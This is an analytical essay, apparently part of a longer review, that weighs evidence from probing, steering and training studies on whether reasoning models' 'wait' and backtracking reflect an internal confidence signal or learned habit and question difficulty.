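If wrong first answers are common, solutions with a "wait" at the end of line 3 will be right more often than those that stop there, and rewarding right answers makes the word more probable at that point. The change carries over to contexts with similar activations, so what the model learns depends on which contexts those are. The activations at the end of line 3 reflect several facts: the model has just stated an answer, the problem involves two-digit multiplication, and 58 and 68 were nearly tied. All three were true when "wait" led to a right answer, and nothing in the reward identifies which one was the reason.

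One might expect a long training run to favor the best predictor of error. How strongly it does so depends on how much harm a needless check does. Suppose that 60% of a model's first answers are right, and that checking corrects half of the wrong ones but makes 2% of the right ones wrong. Suppose also that the difficulty cue is present for 90% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, and that the confidence signal perfectly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

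| What the model does after its first answer | Accuracy | Average reward if each check costs 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never checks | 60.0% | 0.600 |
| Always checks (habit) | 78.8% | 0.738 |
| Checks when the cue is present | 77.5% | 0.745 |
| Checks only when its confidence is low | 80.0% | 0.780 |

When checks carry no penalty, checking out of blind habit does almost as well as checking guided by a perfect confidence signal, and better than checking prompted by the cue in the text. Habit trails the perfect signal by only 1.2 percentage points, and would trail a realistic signal by less. Penalizing each check widens the gap with the perfect signal to 4.2 points. DeepSeek's reward for right answers included no such penalty, so in a case like this one it would put little pressure on the model to check selectively.

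Some training objectives even favour length in wrong solutions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores each solution against its group and, in the version of the formula Liu and colleagues give, divides each solution's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. For a wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58, this gives −0.00058 per token if the solution has 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 if it has 10,000. Every token in the longer solution, including each "wait", is therefore discouraged a tenth as strongly. Among right solutions, the same division favours short ones.

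This could produce something that looks like adaptive effort. A model's solutions would grow longer on problems it usually fails and shorter on problems it usually solves, because of an averaging rule and without any signal about how its work was going. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several public implementations of PPO, an older training method. When they removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong solutions stopped getting progressively longer. They suggest that the division by length may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's solutions, but this is uncertain because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't contain it.

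### What imitation teaches and what reward teaches

If habit explains "wait", it should show most clearly in a model that learned to backtrack purely by copying. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. It had 17 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and had never seen ordinary text. They taught it to play Countdown, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

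A search program generated the training traces. It followed one sequence of operations to the end and, if the result missed the target, returned to an earlier choice and tried another. It solved 57% of 500,000 puzzles. One model learned to reproduce the complete traces, including the dead ends. A second model learned only the correct solutions to the puzzles the program had solved, and could make several independent attempts at test time.

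The imitating model tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made more, and it solved much the same set of puzzles. For an equal amount of computation, it did worse than the model trained on correct solutions, which solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Next-word prediction gives as much credit for entering a dead end as for leaving it, so the model learned to do both. (On Sudoku, where the search is deeper, the imitating model did better than its rival.)

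Explaining this behaviour does not require a confidence signal. The model's wrong turns are copied habits, and it backtracks when it has used all the numbers without reaching the target, which any reader of the trace can see.

Qin and colleagues then trained the imitating model with reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. It solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, more than the program it had learned from, and the set of puzzles it solved matched the program's less closely than before. Reinforcement learning can evidently move a model away from a habit it copied. But this result doesn't show that the model learned to monitor itself, since a better search strategy could still depend entirely on the numbers in the puzzle.

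*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) makes the same point more sharply with a mathematical result. It represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. W branches lead away from a fork, and only one ends at the target. Each branch is a chain of K links, and each link has L parallel edges between its two ends. The probabilities of the model's next step depend only on which edge it has just crossed and in which direction.

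Wei and Kim first train this model to imitate shortest solutions. These never contain a backward step, so the model learns to go forward with near certainty and learns nothing about going back. When it is returning from the end of a wrong branch, one edge at the near end of each link continues back towards the fork and L edges lead forward again. With L = 5, the model continues back with probability 1/6 and otherwise goes all the way to the dead end again. Wei and Kim prove that the expected time to find the target is of order $WL^K$, which grows exponentially with the length of the branches.

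Their reinforcement learning uses the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{the walk reaches the target}\} - \beta \times \text{length}$$

where β sets the price of each step. The model now practises on its own walks, including the bad ones, and long wandering in a wrong branch lowers its reward. It learns to keep going forward when it is heading forward and to keep going back when it is heading back. The expected time falls to order $WK$. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 links and L = 5, the trained model needed about 900 steps, whereas $L^K$ alone is about 30 billion.

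The proof compares reward with imitation of perfect solutions, so it doesn't rule out teaching backtracking by imitation. Wei and Kim also prove that a fresh model becomes efficient by imitating the traces of a model trained with reward. The outcome therefore depends on whether the training examples include backtracking.

The model is relevant to the question about "wait" because it backtracks with very little information. It has no estimate of whether it is in the right branch, and its choices don't depend on which target it is meant to find. It turns round at a dead end because the graph allows no other move, and it keeps going back because doing so from that position was rewarded. Efficient backtracking can therefore be learned from reward without any confidence signal, so finding it in a larger model isn't enough to show that such a signal is present.

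Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, found a similar advantage for reward in actual language models. Two models learned to solve mazes by imitating 30,000 solutions from a program and were then trained with reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. The researchers put each model at 2,500 dead ends and measured the probability it gave to stepping back. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 0.7% to 15.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 6.5% to 16.9% in SmolLM3-3B. But Qwen3-8B still gave stepping back zero probability at 1,824 of the dead ends, so it had hardly learned a general rule for them.

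Reinforcement learning also made both models' paths through the mazes less varied, as measured by entropy, while backtracking rose. This is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which a model backtracks when its probability is spread over many possible next steps. Backtracking could still depend on a signal about correctness, because a model can put nearly all its probability on one next step even when its activations indicate that the current path is failing.

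For mathematics, Saha and colleagues took part of a correct solution, added a line from the solution to a different problem, and let the model continue. They measured how often correct final answers stayed correct despite this distractor.

| Model | Distilled | Trained by reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 13.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.0% | 14.4% |
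| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.7% | 81.8% |

The first two rows are the better test because they show the same distilled model before and after reinforcement learning, while the other two compare separate training routes from the same base model. Some of the difference reflects general ability, since the Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning also did slightly better without a distractor (26.4% against 23.6%). Allowing for that, it kept about half of its right answers when a distractor was added, and the distilled version kept about 38%. The length bias can't explain the result for the models Saha and colleagues trained themselves, because they used Liu and colleagues' corrected objective and didn't reward length.

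It is less clear that the models noticed anything. In the example that Saha and colleagues print, the distractor interrupts the sum of a series and gives two values for an unknown c that appears nowhere else. The model continues with the next term, without a "wait", a correction or a return to an earlier step. It therefore recovers without backtracking in the text, and from a mistake it didn't make. A line about c is out of place for any reader, so a model could pass the test by responding to the text alone.

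### "It was trained in, so it isn't metacognition"

Qin and colleagues conclude more broadly from their imitating model that people have a metacognitive awareness that models lack, because models trained to predict the next word imitate whatever they see. They write that a child who learns to correct mistakes in mathematics understands that the goal is to get the right answer, not to make an error and then fix it. Their experiment supports this conclusion for a small model that copied a search program. The general argument would be that training produced the behaviour, and behaviour produced by training is only a pattern, so it can't be metacognition.

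The second step would exclude too much. Experimenters teach animals to decline hard questions by rewarding them over many trials, and pupils learn to check their sums because teachers mark them. Carruthers and Williams do deny that declining is metacognitive, but they base this on what guides the animal's choice, not on the fact that it was trained. In Proust's mechanism, the second accumulator learns from earlier successes and failures, so on her account learning is part of how procedural metacognition works.

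Training could even make a model's behaviour qualify as procedural metacognition, since the fourth condition concerns how the link between signal and response came about. A model that learned to write "wait" through reward might meet this condition, depending on which feature of the context the reward linked more strongly to the word.

How a behaviour arose still affects how strongly it indicates uncertainty. An animal rewarded for declining a certain kind of pattern may simply have learned which patterns to decline, so experimenters need to test it on patterns it hasn't met. Reasoning models call for the same caution, and later experiments try to distinguish the explanations in this way. Unlike monkeys, models can also learn to hesitate from human writing, so a base model can write "wait" before any training that rewards correct answers. The word in a model's trace is therefore weaker evidence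 of uncertainty than a monkey's choice to decline, even if the mechanisms behind them turn out to be alike.

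## Confidence, fluency and difficulty: what signals a model has about its own work

Premise 2, that reasoning models carry a signal of whether they are on the right track, needs more direct evidence than the fact that they write "wait". Papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another.

### Four quantities that come apart

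Take the point just after line 3 of the pencil trace, where the model has written that the answer is 383.

- **Uncertainty about the next word** is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token.
- **Uncertainty about the answer** is the entropy over final answers. To estimate it, one lets the model continue from this point many times and counts how often each answer comes out at the end.
- **Confidence in the current line** is an internal quantity that predicts whether what the model has just written is right, in this case whether 383 is.
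- **Difficulty** is how often solvers in general get the problem wrong. It doesn't depend on this model's attempt.

Any two of these can differ.

| Pair | A case where they differ |
| --- | --- |
| Next word and answer | The model is bound to give 393, but "So", "Thus", "Hence" and "That" are equally likely to open the sentence: 2 bits of entropy over words, 0 over answers |
| Next word and current line | After "398 − 15 =", the number 383 is almost certain to come next, even if the model's activations mark 398 as doubtful |
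| Next word and difficulty | In a geometry problem that defeats most people, "triangle" is still the obvious word after "Let ABC be a" |
| Answer and current line | The model has written 383 but would correct it in nearly every continuation, so its final answer is predictable and its confidence in 383 is low |
| Answer and difficulty | Most people don't know an obscure date, but the model's training text repeated it often, so the model gives the same date every time |
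| Current line and difficulty | Two attempts at one problem contain 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 4 = 58. The problem is equally hard in both, but only one attempt is going well |

The case of many wordings causes trouble for a common measure. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) measures a model's internal certainty by the perplexity of its answer, where lower values mean more confidence. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is

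$$\left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose the model states the right answer in four tokens, with a probability of 0.25 for the first token and 1 for each of the others. The perplexity is 4 to the power of 1/4, or about 1.41. If the model states a wrong answer in a stock phrase whose tokens all have probability 1, the perplexity is 1. Lower perplexity is read as higher confidence, so the wrong answer counts as the more confident one, only because there was one way to word it.

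Premise 2 is about confidence in the current line of reasoning. Difficulty is the quantity most easily mistaken for it, because almost everyone gets hard problems wrong.

### Fluency in people and in transformers

People judge whether they know something partly by how easily it comes to mind. On Koriat's account, someone trying to recall a name can't check the missing name itself, so she judges whether she knows it by what her search turns up and how easily. Ease is often a good cue, because we process familiar things easily and much of what we encounter repeatedly is true.

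Experimenters can break that link by repeating a false statement or printing it so that it is easier to read, which makes people more inclined to believe it. Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer reviewed such experiments and argued that ease of reading, pronouncing and remembering all affect judgment in similar ways. So the cue can mislead people even when they use it as they usually do.

In a transformer (the type of network behind these models), fluency could correspond to the probability the model gives to its own text or to how early in the layers its prediction settles. Researchers can measure the second by converting the residual stream after each layer into a provisional next-word prediction. For "17 × 20 =", 340 might be the top prediction from the middle layers onward, whereas for "17 × 4 =", the top prediction might alternate between 58 and 68 until the last layer.

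Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, compared the first candidate with the confidence that models state when asked. They studied Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and one reasoning model, Magistral Small 24B, to test whether a model works out its confidence only when asked or already has it. Attention lets a model, at one position in the text, take in information from earlier positions. By blocking attention between chosen positions, they found that the model gathers information from the tokens of its answer, stores it at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it from there when it states its confidence.

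That stored information predicted stated confidence considerably better than token probabilities alone, and Kumaran and colleagues interpret it as an evaluation of the answer's quality rather than just a measure of fluency. This goes a little further than the evidence, because some of the variation in stated confidence that the probabilities left unexplained could be unrelated to correctness, such as a tendency to sound sure about certain topics. The comparison also covers only probability, so it doesn't show how much the depth at which a prediction settles contributes. Nor can a correlation show whether fluency raises confidence. To test that as the human experiments did, one would have to reword a wrong solution until the model assigned it high probability and see whether its confidence rose.

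The location is still interesting because, in a reasoning trace, a model would write "wait" at about the first position after it proposes an answer.

### Reading correctness in mid-trace

Researchers can use a probe to look for a model's confidence in its current line of reasoning without asking the model anything. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They cut each trace into chunks at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model extract the answer in each chunk and mark it right or wrong. They then trained the probes on the activations at each chunk's last token. These probes predict whether the current answer is correct, unlike the probes that predict which answer a model will finally choose.

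The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, 0.82 on grade-school arithmetic and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A 32-billion-parameter model passed 0.9 on a harder competition, though it had only 25 problems. The scores were also fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored around 80% were right. The average gap between score and accuracy was mostly under 10 percentage points and at worst 14.

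Such a probe may detect how difficult a problem is rather than how confident the model is. Zhang and colleagues didn't control for difficulty, which could account for much of the probe's performance. About 77% of the Llama model's answers on MATH were right. Suppose that 70% of the answers came from easy problems, where 95% were right, and 30% from hard ones, where 35% were right, which also gives 77% overall. A classifier that knew only whether each problem was easy or hard would then have an AUC of 0.86, slightly above the probe's 0.84.

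Some of their other results bear on this:

- Early in a chunk, well before the answer, the probe's accuracy was about 65%, and it rose to 79% at the end. The problem doesn't get any easier along the way, so the probe picks up something about the attempt. But the text of the attempt is also growing, and a good reader with no access to the activations might improve too.
- A probe trained on arithmetic had an AUC of only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. If there is one general confidence signal in this model, the arithmetic probe didn't find it. (Transfer in the other direction was better, at 0.77.)
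- The same method worked worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model without long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think training on long traces may strengthen the signal, although the ordinary model's short solutions make the comparison loose.

They then used the probe to stop the Llama model at the first answer scored above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy barely changed (88.2% against 88.6%). At the same token budget, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, while stopping every trace after a fixed number of chunks gave about 82.5%. So the activations contain information that would let the model stop sooner, but the model often keeps going. However, a probe that detected only difficulty would also save tokens, by stopping early on easy problems. A cleaner test is whether the probe ranks correct attempts above incorrect ones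 across many attempts at the same problem.

### A signal that decides whether to answer

The best evidence that a confidence signal changes what a model does comes from factual question answering, a simpler task than reasoning. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in four phases. They gave the models 1,000 four-option questions and looked at when the models declined to answer.

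**Phase 1** measured the models' confidence when they could not yet decline to answer. Each model had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave that option, corrected for overconfidence using 1,000 other questions. They also showed each model its own answer and asked for a rating in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

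**Phase 2** repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered the rest with 69.1% accuracy. Its confidence from Phase 1 predicted where it abstained. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and near that point it was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when its confidence was 10 points higher.

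Unlike the probe study, this phase controlled for each question's difficulty, how easily Wikipedia yielded relevant text, and ten numbers summarizing the question's content. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these. The difficulty score was GPT-4o's own accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled, so it doesn't measure difficulty for solvers in general. This makes the test stricter for GPT-4o, because confidence on a given occasion has to predict abstaining beyond what the model's usual accuracy on the question would. But a score from 20 runs is noisy, and the ten content numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the content measure, so the controls may not have removed all the influence of difficulty and content. Confidence alone also left most of the variation in abstaining unexplained.

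In **Phase 3**, the researchers steered Gemma's confidence. They built a steering direction from 25 questions with a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, and 25 with a small gap, all answered correctly. They then applied it while Gemma handled 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

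Steering could have worked by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence it required to answer. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. Here, each unit of steering lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82. About 0.55 of that (67.1%) came from a shift of probability from abstaining towards the real answers. Another 0.22 (26.2%) came from a change of policy, meaning a different chance of abstaining at the same level of confidence.

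These percentages are less informative than they look. A direct effect of 0.32 remained, which is another 39%, so the three shares come to about 132%, though the researchers note that the parts needn't add up to the total in this kind of model. More seriously, the "confidence" step includes the probability of the abstain option itself. A model that picks its most probable option abstains exactly when the abstain option has the highest probability, so the step is close to a restatement of the outcome. The direction used for steering has a similar problem. The gap that defined it also includes the abstain option, so the direction may partly represent abstaining and only partly confidence.

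In **Phase 4**, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the Phase 1 confidence affected GPT-4o's choices about equally. GPT-4o didn't follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the instruction until the researchers found a better wording among 20 paraphrases.

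The quality of a model's confidence signal is separate from the threshold the model applies to it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports this separation in 224,000 trials with four models, where changing the randomness of word choice could shift the threshold independently of how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Two further results fit the first condition for procedural metacognition, that the signal arises from the system's own processing. First, at the last token before Gemma's answer, a probe explained 58% of the variation in probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in verbal confidence. At the end of the question, before the options, it explained almost none of either. Gemma's processing of the topic and wording up to that point therefore didn't predict its confidence, which formed as it processed the options. Second, in all four models,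 verbal confidence helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probabilities, although it was less accurate than they were. Abstention therefore seems to depend on more than how strongly the model favours one option.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Gemma's activations before the answer predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59. This is only slightly better than chance (0.5), but it meets the condition, which requires only better-than-chance prediction.

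None of this is evidence about long reasoning. The models weren't reasoning models, and the prompt asked for a single number with no explanation, gave the option to decline, and explained when to use it. A reasoning model that writes "wait" has already generated thousands of tokens, and no instruction tells it to interrupt itself at that point. Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether confidence triggers backtracking or verification, and whether steering works when uncertainty is spread over a long trace. Experiments with a confidence direction in reasoning models address that question directly.

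### Signals that models leave unused

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) emphasizes that monitoring can exist without control. It adapts a test from human memory research in which people decide which of their answers to volunteer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) claim that language models usually have monitoring without control. They gave nine models 100 problems in text, code and images. Before solving each problem, the model rated from 0 to 1 whether it felt it knew the answer, and afterwards it rated its confidence in its answer.

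The models' confidence ratings mostly predicted success, and ratings given after solving predicted it better than those given before. GPT-OSS's ratings after solving had an AUC of 0.87. Gemma 4's ratings were the weakest, with an AUC of 0.53 before solving and 0.66 after. Even where ratings ranked answers well, many were far too high or too low as probabilities. Models didn't consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low, and several open-weight models wrote more when they were confident.

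Anthropic's models are an exception that the paper's title doesn't mention, because they often wrote less on problems they were confident about. This is roughly what we would expect if a model adjusts its effort to its confidence, but it would also happen if easy problems have short solutions. Length is also a crude measure of control, because more effort may not be worthwhile on a hopeless problem, and a model could interrupt itself in the right places without writing more overall.

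Cao and colleagues then built a program around Claude Sonnet 4.6 that used the model's ratings to decide when to try again. Accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, at two to three times the cost. Most of the gain came on problems where the model had rated its first answer low. Extra attempts also help, however, so the gain can't be credited to the ratings alone. On a sample of 100 questions, the full system reached 47.0% and retrying at random with the same average number of attempts reached 45.7%, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of that size.

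Cao and colleagues found that Sonnet's ratings of different attempts at the same problem hardly varied, with a typical standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems. The ratings therefore mostly distinguish one problem from another, and they were a poor guide to which attempt was best. Similarly, a student who felt equally sure of two conflicting answers would know that the question was hard for her, but not which answer to check. A model needs to distinguish between attempts at the same problem to backtrack at the right moment.

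Reviews also find that models are weaker at control than at monitoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models often don't use monitoring signals to regulate what they do. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring better monitoring, and that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't keep track of the length of its own reasoning traces. These conclusions are compatible with the abstention experiment, where the models had instructions for what to do when unsure, whereas the models in Cao and colleagues' study had no instructions to spend more effort when their ratings were low. A model may have a usable signal and act on it when instructed, yet have no consistent policy for using it without instructions.

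Models may also have access to only a small part of their internal activity. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, using a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers chose a direction in a model's activations and put example sentences in the prompt, each labeled with how strongly the model's activations pointed in that direction. The model then had to label new sentences or produce activations that matched a given label. It did better with more examples, and with directions that had a recognizable meaning or accounted for much of the variation in its activations.

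Zakharova's objection applies to the labelling, since a model could guess a label from the sentence alone if the label follows the sentence's meaning. Failure at the labelling is also hard to interpret, because procedural metacognition doesn't require a model to report anything, and a direction that the model can't describe could still make it write "wait".

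## Does backtracking follow the model's own uncertainty?

If premise 3 is true and a confidence signal makes a model backtrack, the model should backtrack more when it is uncertain. This correlation wouldn't prove the premise, but its absence would be evidence against it.

Backtracking can correlate with a model's uncertainty at two levels. The model may backtrack more on questions it is unsure of, or at the points within a solution where it is unsure. Difficulty cues alone could produce the first correlation without the second. For example, a model might insert "wait" at random points in its traces, but more often when the problem involves long multiplication.

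### Traces in which the answer never wavers

Boppana and colleagues studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on four-option questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. At every point in a trace, their probe estimated the probability that each option would be the model's final choice. For comparison, another language model classified the same partial trace by the option its text favoured, or as unclear.

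On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the final choice at the very start of the reasoning, well before the reader could infer it from the text. The researchers measured this mismatch as the average difference between the rates at which the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy change along the trace. A value near 0 means that the two rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, the value was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on recall questions and 0.227 on science questions. On easy questions, much of the trace reads like deliberation about a choice the model has already made. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

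If "wait" were only part of the performance, it should be as common in settled traces as in others. To test this, the researchers classed a recall trace as settled if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces, 215 met this criterion. A judge model then marked each paragraph that contained a turn in the reasoning.

| Turns per 100 paragraphs | Settled traces | Other traces |
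| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, sudden realizations | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracks | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all turns | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS, all turns | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. But the researchers didn't divide the traces by shifts. They would group a trace in which the probe stays at 70% throughout with the unsettled ones, although nothing in it shifts. The rate of turns also differs only about twofold between the two groups. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 3.8 turns per 100 paragraphs, which implies that the settled traces, where the probed answer never wavered, contained about 28% of its paragraphs and 15% of its turns.

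The twofold difference in both models is still evidence that habit isn't the whole explanation. It is much weaker evidence that backtracking follows the model's own uncertainty rather than cues that a question is difficult. Settled traces come mainly from easy questions, and a question that looks hard could keep the probe's confidence low and independently lead the model to write "wait".

Another of their results suggests that the probe partly measures something about the model, not just the question. They trained probes on smaller distilled models answering the same recall questions. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Because the questions were identical, the difference must come from the models or from the probes, which also worked less well on small models. If the smaller models had also made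 more turns on those questions, this result would have been good evidence for the uncertainty explanation, but the paper reports turn counts only for the two large models.

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern between traces on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They measured the probability of particular words right after a blank line. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that ended in a right answer and 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong one. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from another developer, "Alternatively" averaged 7.8% in right traces and 17.8% in wrong ones. Hard questions produce more wrong traces, so these averages are also confounded by question difficulty.

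The models also rated their own confidence. Ratings rose as words like "therefore" became more probable relative to words like "wait", with a correlation of 0.99 in the distilled model. These correlations rest on only a handful of points, presumably averages for each confidence category, since a correlation of 0.80 in another model wasn't statistically significant. The models gave their ratings after writing the traces, so a model could have lowered its rating because it had read its own "wait".

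### Does "wait" come when the answer shifts?

One of Boppana and colleagues' examples shows what a close link in time between backtracking and a change in the probe's prediction would look like. The question is about the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe at first predicts the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90%. At paragraph 38, the model considers the difference between the two versions and corrects itself, and the probe's prediction switches to another option at about the same point. By contrast, in a trace about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence is above 90% from the first step, and the model goes through all four options three times without any change.

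To find out which example is typical, the researchers defined a shift as a change of 20% in the leading option's probability from one paragraph to the next, then looked for turns in the following ten paragraphs. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in stretches without one on recall questions, but not on science questions. Turns predicted later shifts barely or not at all on either set.

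The paper gives conflicting results for GPT-OSS. The main text reports that turns tend to come before shifts on both sets of questions. The appendix reports that on recall questions a reconsideration followed 59% of shifts, against 35% of stretches without a shift, and that on science questions the pattern was reversed. The results also changed a good deal with window length and shift size. Boppana and colleagues found no consistent relationship in time between turns and shifts.

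The window is wide, too. At DeepSeek-R1's average rate, ten paragraphs would contain a reconsideration about a quarter of the time by chance.

More fundamentally, a shift in the model's answer may be the wrong thing to look for. The shift would come after "wait" if low confidence prompted a re-check that changed the answer, and before it if the answer changed silently and "wait" introduced the new one. Both orders are compatible with a confidence signal, and a model that doubts a right answer, checks it and keeps it may show no shift at all. A better test of premise 3 would measure the model's confidence just before it backtracks, whether or not its answer then changes.

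Hwang and colleagues instead timed each "wait" relative to changes in the probability of the correct answer, which they tracked by forcing the model to answer early. This probability usually jumped rather than rising smoothly. They placed the jump where the average over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four. They call a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall.

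In the pencil trace, the probability of 393 would jump in line 4, where the model corrects 17 × 4. The "wait" that opens line 4 would count as a rethink, and the one in line 6, about pencils or boxes, would count as a recall. The labels depend only on position, so an early "wait" that changes nothing also counts as a rethink.

The researchers compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek distilled one with about 800,000 examples, while the other, s1.1-32B, learned from only about 1,000 traces. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many "waits" as the DeepSeek model, but a rethink in the DeepSeek model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the correct answer's probability. After the jump, the two models wrote "wait" about equally often. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the DeepSeek model wrote it more often.

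Training on a thousand examples was evidently enough to make a model write "wait" freely, but the word was not as good a sign of progress as it was in the model with more training. Hwang and colleagues, who describe their analysis as correlational, suggest that more data teaches a model where to use the word. This is plausible, but the model with more training is also better at mathematics, and might make more progress after a "wait" even if it put the word in the same places.

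The probability they tracked also differs from the model's confidence. Just before line 4 of the pencil trace, the probability of 393 is low, but the model might be nearly certain of 383, so a "wait" before the jump need not come from doubt. The recalls are more informative, because they show that models keep writing "wait" after they can already produce the right answer. Many of these later "waits" must have a cause other than uncertainty about the answer, unless the model's confidence stays low even when its answer has become predictable.

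### Entropy just before a reflection

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, measured uncertainty immediately before the model reconsiders, which is the right place to measure it. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,319 grade-school arithmetic questions and split its reasoning traces into paragraphs. They counted a paragraph as a reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". For each of 50,456 pairs of neighbouring paragraphs, they computed the entropy of the model's next-word predictions in the first paragraph and recorded whether the second was a reflection.

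| Entropy of the earlier paragraph | Before a reflection | Before anything else | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over its words | 0.734 | 0.599 | 0.38 |
| Highest value among its words | 2.401 | 2.028 | 0.50 |

With so many pairs, chance can't explain the differences, but they are modest. If the entropies follow bell-shaped distributions, a paragraph before a reflection has higher average entropy than another paragraph about 61% of the time, and higher peak entropy about 64% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if there were no link.

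The pairs also come from all the questions together, so difficulty could again explain some or all of the link. Suppose that half of the paragraphs come from easy questions, with an entropy of 0.4 and a 20% chance that a reflection follows, and half from hard questions, with 0.8 and 50%. Within each group, entropy has no connection with reflection. But across both groups, the average entropy is 0.69 before a reflection and 0.55 before other paragraphs, which is close to the difference that Yan and colleagues found. Real arithmetic questions may not differ that much in entropy, in which case difficulty would explain only part of the result. Yan and colleagues also found that traces with more reflection were less often right, but they warn against blaming the reflection, because harder questions trigger more of it.

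Their other evidence that uncertainty triggers reflection comes from the model's activations. They took the average difference between activations at the start of reflective paragraphs and at the start of other paragraphs, called it the reflection direction, and measured how far the activations at the end of each trace pointed that way. A classifier used these measurements to predict whether the final answer was right, with an AUC of 0.85 for a distilled 14-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one. For QwQ-32B, the only one of the three that isn't distilled, the AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

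Activations measured at the end of a trace are doubtful evidence of what triggered earlier reflections. By then, they may simply encode how much the model has reflected, which by itself predicts errors because models reflect more on hard questions.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, defines backtracking as a revision of an intermediate step and finds it in 3% to 10% of the chunks of a trace. These revisions come in clusters. If the reflections in Yan and colleagues' data do too, the paragraph before a reflection is often a reflection itself. Such paragraphs may well have high entropy, since many things can follow "Wait, but". In that case, the entropy would be a result of the earlier reflection, not a cause of the later one.

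The workshop paper also measures how well surface features of the trace and the model's activations predict backtracking. Surface features reached an AUC of up to 0.80. Probes on the activations did better, both at detecting a backtrack in progress and at predicting one in the next step. The paper reports the probes' performance in a different measure. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the chunks without a backtrack, the best probe caught 47% of the backtracks.

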